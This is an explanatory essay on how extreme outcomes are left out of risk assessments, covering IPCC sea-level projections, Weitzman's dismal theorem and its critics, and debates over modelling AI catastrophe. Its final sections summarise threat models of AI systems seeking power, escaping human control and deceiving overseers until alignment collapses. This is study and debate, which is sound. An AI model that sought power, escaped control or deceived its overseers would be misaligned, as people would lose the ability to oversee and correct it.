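# Why extreme scenarios drop out of risk assessments that cannot model them

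## How a scenario gets left out of a risk assessment

In a risk assessment, analysts try to answer three questions about a danger: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) presents the answers as a list of "triplets", each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and many analysts still use this format. Governments, engineers and insurers work from such lists when they decide how high to build a sea wall or what to charge for a policy. But analysts can list only outcomes that they have thought of and have some way to estimate, and the worst outcomes often fail one of those conditions.

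In February 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, projected that global average sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because no model could represent it.

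The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calculated a range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios (assumed paths of future greenhouse gas emissions). For the highest, it added up the expansion of warming seawater (0.17 to 0.41 m), the melting of glaciers and small ice caps (0.08 to 0.17 m), and the balance of snowfall and melting on the surface of the two great ice sheets, where a gain in Antarctica roughly offset a loss in Greenland. It also had to account for ice flow, because glaciers at the edges of the ice sheets had recently begun to slide faster into the sea, but it had no model that tied this change to warming. It assumed that the rate of loss from 1993 to 2003, about 0.3 mm a year, would continue for a century, which adds between 3 and 4 cm. A separate row of the table assumed instead that the flow would grow in step with temperature, which would raise the upper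 bound by 0.1 to 0.2 m. The report left that row out of the total and stated that it could not assess how likely either assumption was.

### How the caveat fell away

The full chapter gave the warning next to the numbers in the table and again under the matching figure. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) traced what happened to it next in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. In the summary for policymakers, which far more people read, the warning in the table was reduced to a column header that read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text beneath added that larger values were possible and that the IPCC could give no upper bound. Anyone who copied only the two numbers omitted both the header and this text.

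Some articles reported that the IPCC had cut its upper figure for sea level rise from 88 cm in its 2001 report to 59 cm in its 2007 report. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation that helped approve the 2007 summary, explained why this was wrong on RealClimate (2007), a website run by climate scientists. The 88 cm included an allowance for uncertain ice flow, at least in Greenland, and the 59 cm did not. Compared on the same basis, the two reports projected about the same rise. Rahmstorf also pointed out that the models gave a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961 to 2003, while instruments had recorded 1.8 mm, and concluded that a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out.

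*March of the Lemmings* (Gattuso, 2007), a commentary for a Washington think tank, shows how the IPCC's sea-level range was misread. It gave the range as 7 to 23 inches and called it lower than the previous estimate. It mentioned unknowns about glaciers, but not that the range left them out. It also quoted the IPCC's statement that there was "no consensus" on the size of the ice-flow effect as a reason for calm, although a lack of agreement about the size of an effect is not evidence that it will be small.

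Scientists then disagreed about who was to blame. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's stress on consensus had fixed expected outcomes in policymakers' minds and played down the extremes. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008) called this misleading and replied that the summary did contain the qualifying statements. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) did not dispute that, but answered: "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored." Careful readers could still find what the range left out. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* quoted the range, explained the assumption about ice flow and gave the higher figures of 48 to 79 cm that follow if flow rises with temperature. In 2009, British scientists compared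 their own high-end scenario with the same allowance for ice flow.

The tail of a range of possible outcomes is its rare, extreme end. A tail is fat if probability falls so slowly towards the extreme that the worst outcomes keep much of the weight. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classes global warming as fat-tailed. Truncation means leaving out all outcomes beyond some point, on purpose or by default. The IPCC truncated the upper tail of sea-level rise under deep uncertainty, a state in which the probabilities, and sometimes the possible outcomes, are unknown or in dispute. Kopp and colleagues quote a slightly wider definition, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model is right, what the probabilities are, or how to value the results.

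### Where scenarios drop out

In the sea-level case, analysts left out a scenario because of a gap in the models. A scenario can also drop out before analysts reach the modelling stage, or long after it.

Sometimes a scenario is left out because nobody lists it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on risks from advanced AI, sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who infers future risks only from past experience considers just the first group. More careful statistics cannot add the other two, because an analyst cannot assign a probability to an event that has not been listed. The paper points to the US terrorism insurance programme as one working remedy. The programme sends insurers a full description of an attack that never took place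 and requires them to estimate what they would lose. In one year, the attack was a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

A scenario may also be on the list even though the model has no equation for it. Before 1985, projections of damage to the ozone layer were based on reactions between gases. Chemists knew in theory about reactions on the surfaces of particles, but most researchers discounted them and almost no model included them. Those reactions turned out to cause the unexpected ozone hole over Antarctica. In a passage that Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and colleagues drew a parallel with ice sheets. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. Ice-sheet models of the time did not reproduce the collapse or the way a floating shelf holds back the ice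 behind it.

The problem is more awkward when a model does have an equation but its builders have fitted it only to mild cases. The model still returns a number for a severe case, and nothing in the output marks that number as an extrapolation. The 2007 ice-flow term, for example, extended one decade's rate over a hundred years. Economists have the same problem with the damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. Kemp and colleagues note that few studies have quantified the global effects of 3 °C of warming or more, so there is little evidence to support the function at those temperatures.

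Many assessments also screen out scenarios that fall below a set likelihood. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case scenario, the most damaging one that is physically possible at any likelihood, from the worst *credible* scenario, which must also be considered plausible. British emergency planners make a similar cut when they prepare for a "reasonable worst case". Screening keeps the work manageable, but it assumes that somebody can tell which side of the line a scenario falls on. In 1990, 1995 and 2001 the IPCC left a rapid loss of West Antarctic ice out of its sea-level tables because it judged a large contribution within the century to be "unlikely", then of "low" likelihood, then "very unlikely". In 2007, after observations such as those at Larsen B, it dropped that judgement and wrote that it could not assess the likelihood at all. It still left rapid ice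 loss out of the total, but now for this different reason.

A scenario that survives all this can still disappear in the summary. The median outcome stays the same however bad the worst outcome gets. The mean does change, but it averages a rare disaster with many ordinary outcomes and may match none of them. A range can be misread. In its 2013 report the IPCC gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, meaning that there was roughly a one-in-three chance of a result outside it. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. None read the range as the IPCC intended, and four took it to cover 90% of the probability, which reduced the chance of a result outside it to one in ten. Analysts can avoid some of this by reporting the full probability distribution of outcomes, which Paté-Cornell (2025) describes as the result of a quantitative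 risk analysis.

### Erring on the side of least drama

People who write assessments may also leave out an extreme scenario because they fear seeming alarmist. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, named this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so require more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. In 2001, for instance, the IPCC had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year. Interviews with ozone and ice-sheet researchers pointed to fear of being called alarmist as a motive. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said afterwards that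 it would not put out another press release until it had a complete story. Hansen (2007) recalled that after the first warnings about West Antarctica in 1978, the colleagues who called them alarmist seemed more authoritative.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) attributes the same episodes to a preference for quantities over qualitative judgement rather than a dislike of drama. He notes that plenty of scientists do make dramatic predictions. Some forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and critics, including Schmidt, objected because the forecast had no physical basis, not because it was dramatic. The record that Brysse and colleagues assemble is also short and somewhat mixed, since the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred.

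The 2007 decision on ice flow is the best test of the two readings. Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the IPCC authors had. They could use the existing ice-sheet models with warnings attached, print several rough estimates side by side, label their total a probable lower bound, or hold ice flow constant and leave future changes out. They chose the last. Several of them said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible with the evidence they had. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) traces the decision partly to how the IPCC picked its writing groups and how their members worked together. The lack of a usable model explains most of the choice without any fear of drama, but it does not explain why the IPCC authors didn't label their total a probable lower bound, which required no new model. The least-drama account may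 help explain that, though it remains a hypothesis about motives.

### What an omission does to the arithmetic

A small example shows how much leaving out one scenario can change a risk assessment. Suppose a hazard can cause a loss of 1, 5 or 200, in any unit, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The usual summary is the expected loss, which the analyst calculates by multiplying each loss by its probability, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, and adding the results. Now suppose the analyst drops the loss of 200 because they have no model for it, and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 100%.

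| Loss | Probability | Contribution | Probability after the cut | Contribution after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 90.9% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.45 | 9.1% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 1% | 2.00 | none | none |
| Expected loss | | 3.35 | | 1.36 |

The expected loss falls by about 60% when the analyst removes a scenario with only a 1% chance of happening. A screening rule that dropped every scenario with a probability below 5% would have had the same effect, because it doesn't account for the size of the loss.

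Nobody in this example believes that the loss of 200 is impossible, but leaving it out of the expected value gives the same result as giving it a probability of zero. This affects any decision based on the sum, especially decisions about measures that help only in extreme cases. For example, a safeguard that costs 0.5 and only prevents the worst case is worth 2 by the full calculation, four times its price. When the worst case is left out, the safeguard appears to be worth nothing, and a planner who trusts the figures will reject it.

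Putting the line back requires an estimate of the chance of the worst case. If that chance is 0.5% instead of 1%, and the other two outcomes keep their proportions, the expected loss is 2.36; if it is 2%, the expected loss is 5.34. An analyst with no model of the event may be unable to choose between those probabilities, in which case the result depends mainly on a guess.

It also matters whether the analyst left the extreme out knowingly. Some exclusions rest on evidence. Schmidt rules out a sudden release of Arctic methane large enough to change the global climate, because there is not enough methane there and the Arctic was warmer in earlier periods without any such event. In a case like that, zero is a fair approximation. The IPCC's exclusion in 2007 rested on a lack of models, which is not evidence about whether the event will happen. But the IPCC stated this reason, so British and American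 agencies could see the gap and add their own allowance. Readers of the early ozone projections could not do the same, because hardly anyone had flagged the missing reactions as a gap. Readers can also miss a stated exclusion if the number is later quoted without it.

Views differ on how to treat extremes that the models miss. One is that the result of the assessment depends on these extremes, because a rare loss can be large enough to outweigh everything the model covers. A second is that extremes nobody can model should not determine policy, because the result would then follow from whatever probability someone assumed. A third is that planners should prepare for extremes without giving them probabilities, by testing their plans against a consistent account of how the worst could unfold. One such account is the IPCC's 2021 storyline in which rapid ice loss adds more than a metre to sea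 level by 2100.

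## The case that the omitted extremes decide the answer

In the example with losses of 1, 5 and 200, an analyst who puts the worst case back needs only its probability to calculate the expected loss. But some dangers have no single worst case. For every bad outcome there is a worse and less likely one, so the analyst has to decide how extreme an outcome to include. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that with climate change, the probabilities may shrink so slowly as outcomes get worse that this decision determines the result.

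### A sum that depends on where it stops

If a hazard's smallest possible loss is 1 and the chance of a loss above x is 1/x, a loss above 10 has a one in ten chance and a loss above 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance. The probability density is 1/x², so a loss of x adds x × 1/x², or 1/x, to the expected loss. From 1 to a cut-off L, these contributions sum to ln L, the natural logarithm of L. If the chance of a loss above x is 1/x² instead, the density is 2/x³ and the sum is 2 − 2/L.

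| Cut-off L | Expected loss up to L, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x | Expected loss up to L, if the chance is 1/x² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

With the faster decline, an analyst can stop at 1,000 and miss almost nothing. With the slower one, every tenfold increase in the cut-off adds another 2.3 to the answer, without limit. Two analysts who agree about every probability can then report answers that differ sixfold because one stops at 10 and the other at a million, and more data on losses below 10 would not resolve the difference.

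Both tails are fat, because probability falls more slowly than exponentially in each, but the answer depends on the cut-off for only one.

### Weitzman's argument

Weitzman's result, which he named the dismal theorem, comes from a standard economic model with two dates, today and roughly two centuries ahead. C is future consumption net of all climate damage, with today's level set at 1. The utility of consumption is U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), which rises without limit as C approaches zero. With η = 2, the value Weitzman takes from earlier studies, an extra unit is worth four times as much at half of today's consumption as it is at today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.

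Weitzman measures the stakes by how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee the future one extra unit of consumption. Before discounting for time, that amount is the expected value of C^(−η).

That expected value depends on how uncertain future consumption is. Let y stand for ln C, the growth of consumption between the two dates. If y follows a normal distribution and analysts know its standard deviation s, the tail falls fast enough to keep the expected value finite. But nobody knows s, which in the climate case stands loosely for how strongly the climate and the economy amplify a given rise in greenhouse gases. Weitzman treats the existing studies as n observations from which analysts must infer s. He gives them a prior, a distribution that expresses their beliefs before they see the data, proportional to s^(−k). This form does not depend on the units of measurement. Some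 probability remains on large values of s however large n is.

Analysts must therefore average over bell curves of many different widths. The wide curves contribute little of the probability near the middle but almost all of it far out, so the average has a fatter tail than a bell curve. It is a Student-t distribution, whose density falls only as a power of y, roughly |y|^(−(n + k)). More studies make the density fall faster and the tail thinner, but the density still follows a power law. The result also holds for other starting distributions. Even one that spreads probability evenly between two limits, and so has no tail, gets a fat tail when analysts are unsure how far apart the limits are.

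As y falls, the probability shrinks as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially. Suppose n + k is 10 and η is 2. Between y = −10 and y = −20, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of nearly 500 million. For any finite amount of data, the exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. But this happens at levels of consumption nobody could live on. At y = −10, consumption is already less than a 20,000th of today's.

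Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, called D for "death", and ties it to λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. Economists estimate a similar quantity for individuals, the "value of a statistical life", at around 100 times a person's consumption. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% for λ = 100 and 0.1% for λ = 1,000. The floor makes every expected value finite, but by the theorem the expected value grows without limit as λ rises, and nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation.

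In one of Weitzman's examples, a catastrophe that would end life has a probability of 0.5%, η is 2 and λ is 1,000. Society would then give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. By the same formulas, with the probability still at 0.5%, the figure is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000.

Weitzman drew on 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Averaging their upper tails gave roughly a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. After allowing for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils and similar sources, he settled on a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and did not rest his argument on them. He objected to modellers treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. He wanted them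 to extend their simulations to losses of 99% of consumption or more before discarding the rest of the tail.

### Is the tail fat enough?

William Nordhaus built DICE, one of the best-known integrated assessment models, which combine the climate, the economy and emissions to compare policies. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but argues that it applies only under special conditions. In his example, a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault to allow for the worst earthquake in 100 years. If allowing for rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, planners can ignore them. Under what Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, the distance changes a good deal but eventually settles, so the tail matters and a best policy still exists. Under strong tail dominance, the case in the dismal theorem, the distance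 keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres as planners consider rarer events, and no best distance exists.

Nordhaus shows that if the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k (a different k from Weitzman's), the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as η is below k + 1. A fat tail therefore makes this value infinite only if it is fat enough relative to society's aversion to risk. Weitzman gets an infinite value for any positive η only because his fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes collapse far more likely than a fat tail in consumption itself would.

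He then looked for such a tail in economic history. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per head fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. The sizes of the falls followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the few falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure for the exponent, Nordhaus calculated that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

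The margin is smaller than that, because the exponents describe the chance of falling below a given level, while k in the formula describes the density, whose exponent is one lower. With that correction the threshold is 3, and for the deepest falls it is 2.4, not far above Weitzman's value of 2. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a collapsed country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them.

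Nordhaus also disputed the temperature figures. He argued that if the 22 studies are even partly independent, pooling them should give a narrower range than averaging their upper limits. He also argued that ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica limit climate sensitivity to about 12 °C, and that cutting off the distribution there rules out strong tail dominance.

Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had answered an earlier version of these objections. He granted that nobody knows the best way to combine the studies, but said that most climate scientists treat them as rival models rather than repeated measurements of one quantity. He would still find the probability disturbing if it dropped from 5% to 2%. A limit on temperature does not cap the harm either, because no one knows the damage function at such temperatures.

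Critics also objected to the utility function because, taken literally, it implies that a society would spend almost everything to remove any chance of zero consumption, however remote. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same function in his own models. If the function can produce absurd results in extreme cases, then the moderate results from those models also depend on a choice that nobody has justified for such cases.

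The averaging step has a weakness too. Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that Weitzman's fat tail comes from his fat-tailed prior for s. Another common way to represent ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, gives an exponential prior, which makes the resulting tail thin. The theorem therefore depends on a particular way of representing ignorance, not on ignorance alone.

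### Weitzman's fallback

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the infinite value "a side show" and says the real trouble is that results change greatly with assumptions nobody can check. He fitted two curves to climate sensitivity, one fat-tailed and one normal. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of more than 6 °C is 6% under the fat-tailed curve and 2% under the normal one. For more than 10 °C, the chances are 1.4% and 0.00007%, which differ by a factor of 20,000. An analyst cannot use evidence about the middle of the range to choose between the curves.

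Most of Nordhaus's objections do not apply to this weaker claim, since it does not depend on an infinite value or a particular prior. It is also less useful to a government. Weitzman thought fat tails were a reason to cut emissions more deeply than the usual models imply, but he admitted that he could not say how much more deeply.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case of strong tail dominance, though he still urged analysts to watch for one. Weitzman put the burden on anyone who assumes a thin tail. He argued that a policymaker who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should lean towards the fat tail, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does much more harm than wrongly preparing for one. He compared this to a homeowner who hears from one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and from another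 that it is essential. The comparison works best when the insurance is cheap, but it may not be, since the answers in his own example fall between 33% and 98% of consumption.

Several economists also objected that the theorem leaves out policy. The infinite price applies only to the first small amount of consumption that people guarantee to the future. After that, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the price becomes finite and the best transfer is less than all of today's consumption. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee future consumption, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that disaster remains possible under a wide range of policies. In his version, spending only makes high temperatures less likely. If damage grows with the square of temperature, as in DICE, and the density of extreme warming falls as 1/T², expected welfare has no finite value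 once η exceeds 1.5.

The economist Robert Pindyck disputed the idea that a fat-tailed risk must be worse than a thin-tailed one. According to Millner, he capped the value of an extra unit of consumption and found that, depending on the cap, a society may prefer the fat-tailed risk. Weitzman's own 2011 figures suggest how this can happen. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of more than 5 °C of warming is 25% under the fat-tailed curve and 29% under the thin-tailed normal curve, because the normal curve puts more probability on moderately high temperatures. If 5 °C already does grave harm, the thin-tailed curve can justify more effort to limit warming.

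Weitzman accepted part of this. He wrote that a fat tail in temperature has little effect unless damage also rises steeply. The result depends on the tail of the final welfare loss, which temperature, damage, risk aversion and discounting jointly determine. On that view, severe outcomes well inside the range that models cover can support the case for strong action, as long as the models do not understate the harm there.

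### Extreme warming arrives late

The two-date model also leaves out how long extreme warming would take. The ocean absorbs heat slowly, and the higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its final temperature. The first degree of warming comes sooner if sensitivity is 4 °C than if it is 2 °C, but the full 4 °C takes longer to arrive than the full 2 °C would. The climate scientist Gerard Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman conclude that temperatures in the fat tail would take many centuries to reach. Their 2013 paper is *Climate sensitivity: should the fat tail wag the policy dog?*, which Bauman summarises on his website, Stand Up Economist. At a discount rate of only 1% a year, a loss 400 years from now counts for less than a fiftieth of the same loss today.

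Millner shows the effect with a simple equation. Warming at time t after carbon dioxide doubles is S × [1 − exp(−K√t / S)], where S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. This never exceeds K√t, however large S is, so the temperature at any date has an upper limit even if the distribution of S has none.

This is the most damaging reply to Weitzman's use of climate sensitivity, but it has limits. Roe and Bauman find that the fat tail has little influence if analysts assume that large damages occur only at very high temperatures and that the economy grows substantially, two assumptions they call common but controversial. Millner adds that the maximum possible warming rises with time. If consumption would fall to zero at some finite temperature, the climate could eventually reach that temperature, and any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely negative when η is 1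 or more.

Weitzman conceded in 2009 that the highest temperatures would probably come last. A catastrophe gets less weight if it is distant and more if λ is high, and he saw no firm basis for deciding which effect is larger. The climate's slowness also makes mistakes harder to reverse. Nordhaus had suggested that society could watch the climate and change course if warming turned out badly. Weitzman replied in his 2011 article that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, about 650 would remain after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. He accepted that reflecting sunlight might lower temperatures faster, but warned that this also carries fat-tailed risks.

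### Testing the models for a fat tail

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) examined whether working climate-economic models behave like Weitzman's. They used the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. They estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, the power at which the chance of very high values declines. In the example at the start, a chance of 1/x has an index of 1 and a chance of 1/x² has an index of 2. Anthoff and Tol restate the dismal theorem as a tail index below 1, where the average does not exist.

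They ran DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, 100,000 times each with randomly drawn inputs. The table gives one of their six estimators, for a risk aversion of 1. The columns differ in how much the model discounts future welfare just because it comes later.

| Model | Tail index at 0.1% a year | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

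The averages from DICE and PAGE converge. FUND, which Tol developed, behaves as the theorem predicts unless the discount rate is high. Anthoff and Tol trace the difference between FUND and DICE to how the models apply damage. DICE multiplies consumption by a factor, so some always remains, while FUND subtracts damage from consumption and can reduce it to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its builders drew the uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits. PAGE's tail is thin partly because of those limits, so it isn't evidence that the real tail is thin.

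Anthoff and Tol also tested 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index came out between about 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the estimator and on how much weight they gave each paper, and did not differ significantly from 1. They could not reject the dismal theorem, but that does not confirm it. The test measures modellers' assumptions, so more papers built on the same assumptions would not show how the climate or the economy behaves at 10 °C.

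For policy, they advise running such a test before relying on a model's average. They found that the discount rates in recent official US estimates did not produce a tail fat enough to undermine the average. At 2.5%, the lowest constant rate they tried, the index for FUND was still only 1.03.

A finite average can also depend heavily on the tail. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, by the philosopher David Frank (2017), cites a study in which Simon Dietz ran PAGE with a fat-tailed risk of catastrophe and capped the loss at 99% of consumption. For a path that stabilises greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the average social cost was $378 a tonne under one set of discounting assumptions and $224 under another. The US government's figure from the same model was about $43, but it used different discounting, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Weitzman had suggested that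 the dispute over discounting might be secondary to the dispute over catastrophe, but both matter in Dietz's results.

### Choosing which outcomes a model admits

A modeller has to decide whether a model's inputs have an upper limit and whether its economy can collapse. Data on mild warming cannot settle either question, so either choice could be wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. The model may contribute to a government doing too little before a disaster if it excludes collapse, or spending heavily against something that never happens if it includes it. Choosing which error to risk is partly an ethical judgement, because it depends on which would be worse.

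Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to state their uncertainties honestly and to manage these risks. He concludes that those who ignore or play down catastrophe in their models probably fail in that duty. But Weitzman's method also raises ethical problems, because it requires a price for civilisation. Economists would have to scale up the value of a statistical life, which they infer from surveys and from how people behave towards small risks of death. It is doubtful whether such behaviour should set the price of a life, and unclear whether losing a civilisation is worse than losing the same number of lives separately.

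Millner reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He shows that a different utility function, U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1 − η), with ζ and ν constant, keeps every expected value finite even with a fat tail. When ν is above about 1, its exact value hardly affects the valuation. Between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, however, the value of an extra unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million. ν expresses how bad a society considers its own ruin to be, and it cannot be determined from climate data.

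Surveys may not yield a finite value for society's loss from a catastrophe. Millner shows that adding up individual preferences can produce an infinite social loss even if every person puts a finite value on catastrophe, because the few most fearful people can dominate the total. Weitzman's formula also leaves out population size. In effect, it measures a future by the average welfare of the survivors, although a catastrophe that drives consumption towards zero would leave few or none. Millner prefers a rule that counts each additional life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level, and catastrophes weigh less in the total under that rule.

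## The case for leaving out what cannot be modelled

Weitzman advised governments to lean towards caution when no data can settle how much weight a catastrophe deserves. A sceptic can draw the opposite lesson, that a number somebody has to make up should not decide policy. Such sceptics can accept that the extreme scenario is possible and still think governments should not take costly measures against it until someone can show how it would happen and how likely it is.

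One reason is that strangers can find the mistakes in a written model. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon overtakes human abilities, along with a statistical model of the timing. A blogger who writes as titotal examined the model and found that the forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years from almost any starting point. A simple curve with three parameters fitted the past data equally well and gave drastically different predictions. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted these findings in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and saw them as vindicating his long-standing demand for formal modelling and peer review. If the forecasters had offered only a hunch, titotal would have had little to check. Even so, as with Weitzman's two climate curves,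 readers can see that someone chose a curve but may be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

Without a model, advocates of opposing policies can each give the outcome they fear enough weight to outweigh everything else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such a conflict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If the worst danger is an AI system that escapes human control, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched organisations control powerful AI. But if the worst danger is people using AI for terrorism or to undermine democracy, that concentration of power is a threat, and defenders need wide access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse.

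Governments also have too little money and attention to act on every disaster that someone can describe. Planners could shorten the list with Nordhaus's test of whether the best policy keeps changing as they consider rarer events, but they need a model to run it. Even a modelled extreme can get too much attention, as some critics say of the highest emissions scenario.

### Cowen's request for a model

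In March 2023, Cowen published an essay that The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also warned that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things hold together.

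Two months later, Cowen made a more specific complaint on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the exchange. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and that after about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". With Covid and climate change, he said, anyone can look at many models, decide whether to like them, and see how they do against data.

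He left open the possibility that the danger was real. On the podcast he said that no idea should be dismissed, and he invited people who were worried to publish their models. In the March essay he supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and said he had funded some of it. He also signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

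Cowen concluded that AI development should go ahead, but he had grounds other than the missing model. He argued that the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway, so keeping things as they were was not possible, and that a pause would give up large benefits and help China. In a newspaper column, *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), he asked for a cost-benefit analysis that would count the other disasters AI might prevent, such as an asteroid strike. He admitted that the debate was "largely about priors", the beliefs people hold before they see evidence, and listed his own, including that decentralised societies are fairly robust. According to the episode summary he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thought that people worried about AI were too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain.

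His comparison with climate change gives climate economics too much credit. Scientists have tested climate models against observed warming, but economic models such as DICE extrapolate in the catastrophic cases, which are the closest parallel to human extinction from AI.

Cowen was also wrong that nobody had tried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and given each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

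| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
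| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics can now say which premise is wrong, as Cowen asked, but the test against data that he also asked for is missing. The result is also sensitive to changes in the premises' probabilities. Lowering each of the first five by 15 percentage points gives a total of about 1%, and raising each by the same amount gives about 17%. One forum commenter also doubted that a chain suits this risk. A chain requires every premise to hold, while a disaster might happen in several ways.

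Researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project had also published a report in 2022. They mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about AI catastrophe in software that can take in probability estimates and show how changing one affects the others. This helps people find where they disagree, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. After Cowen's challenge, another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems can deceive their overseers. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

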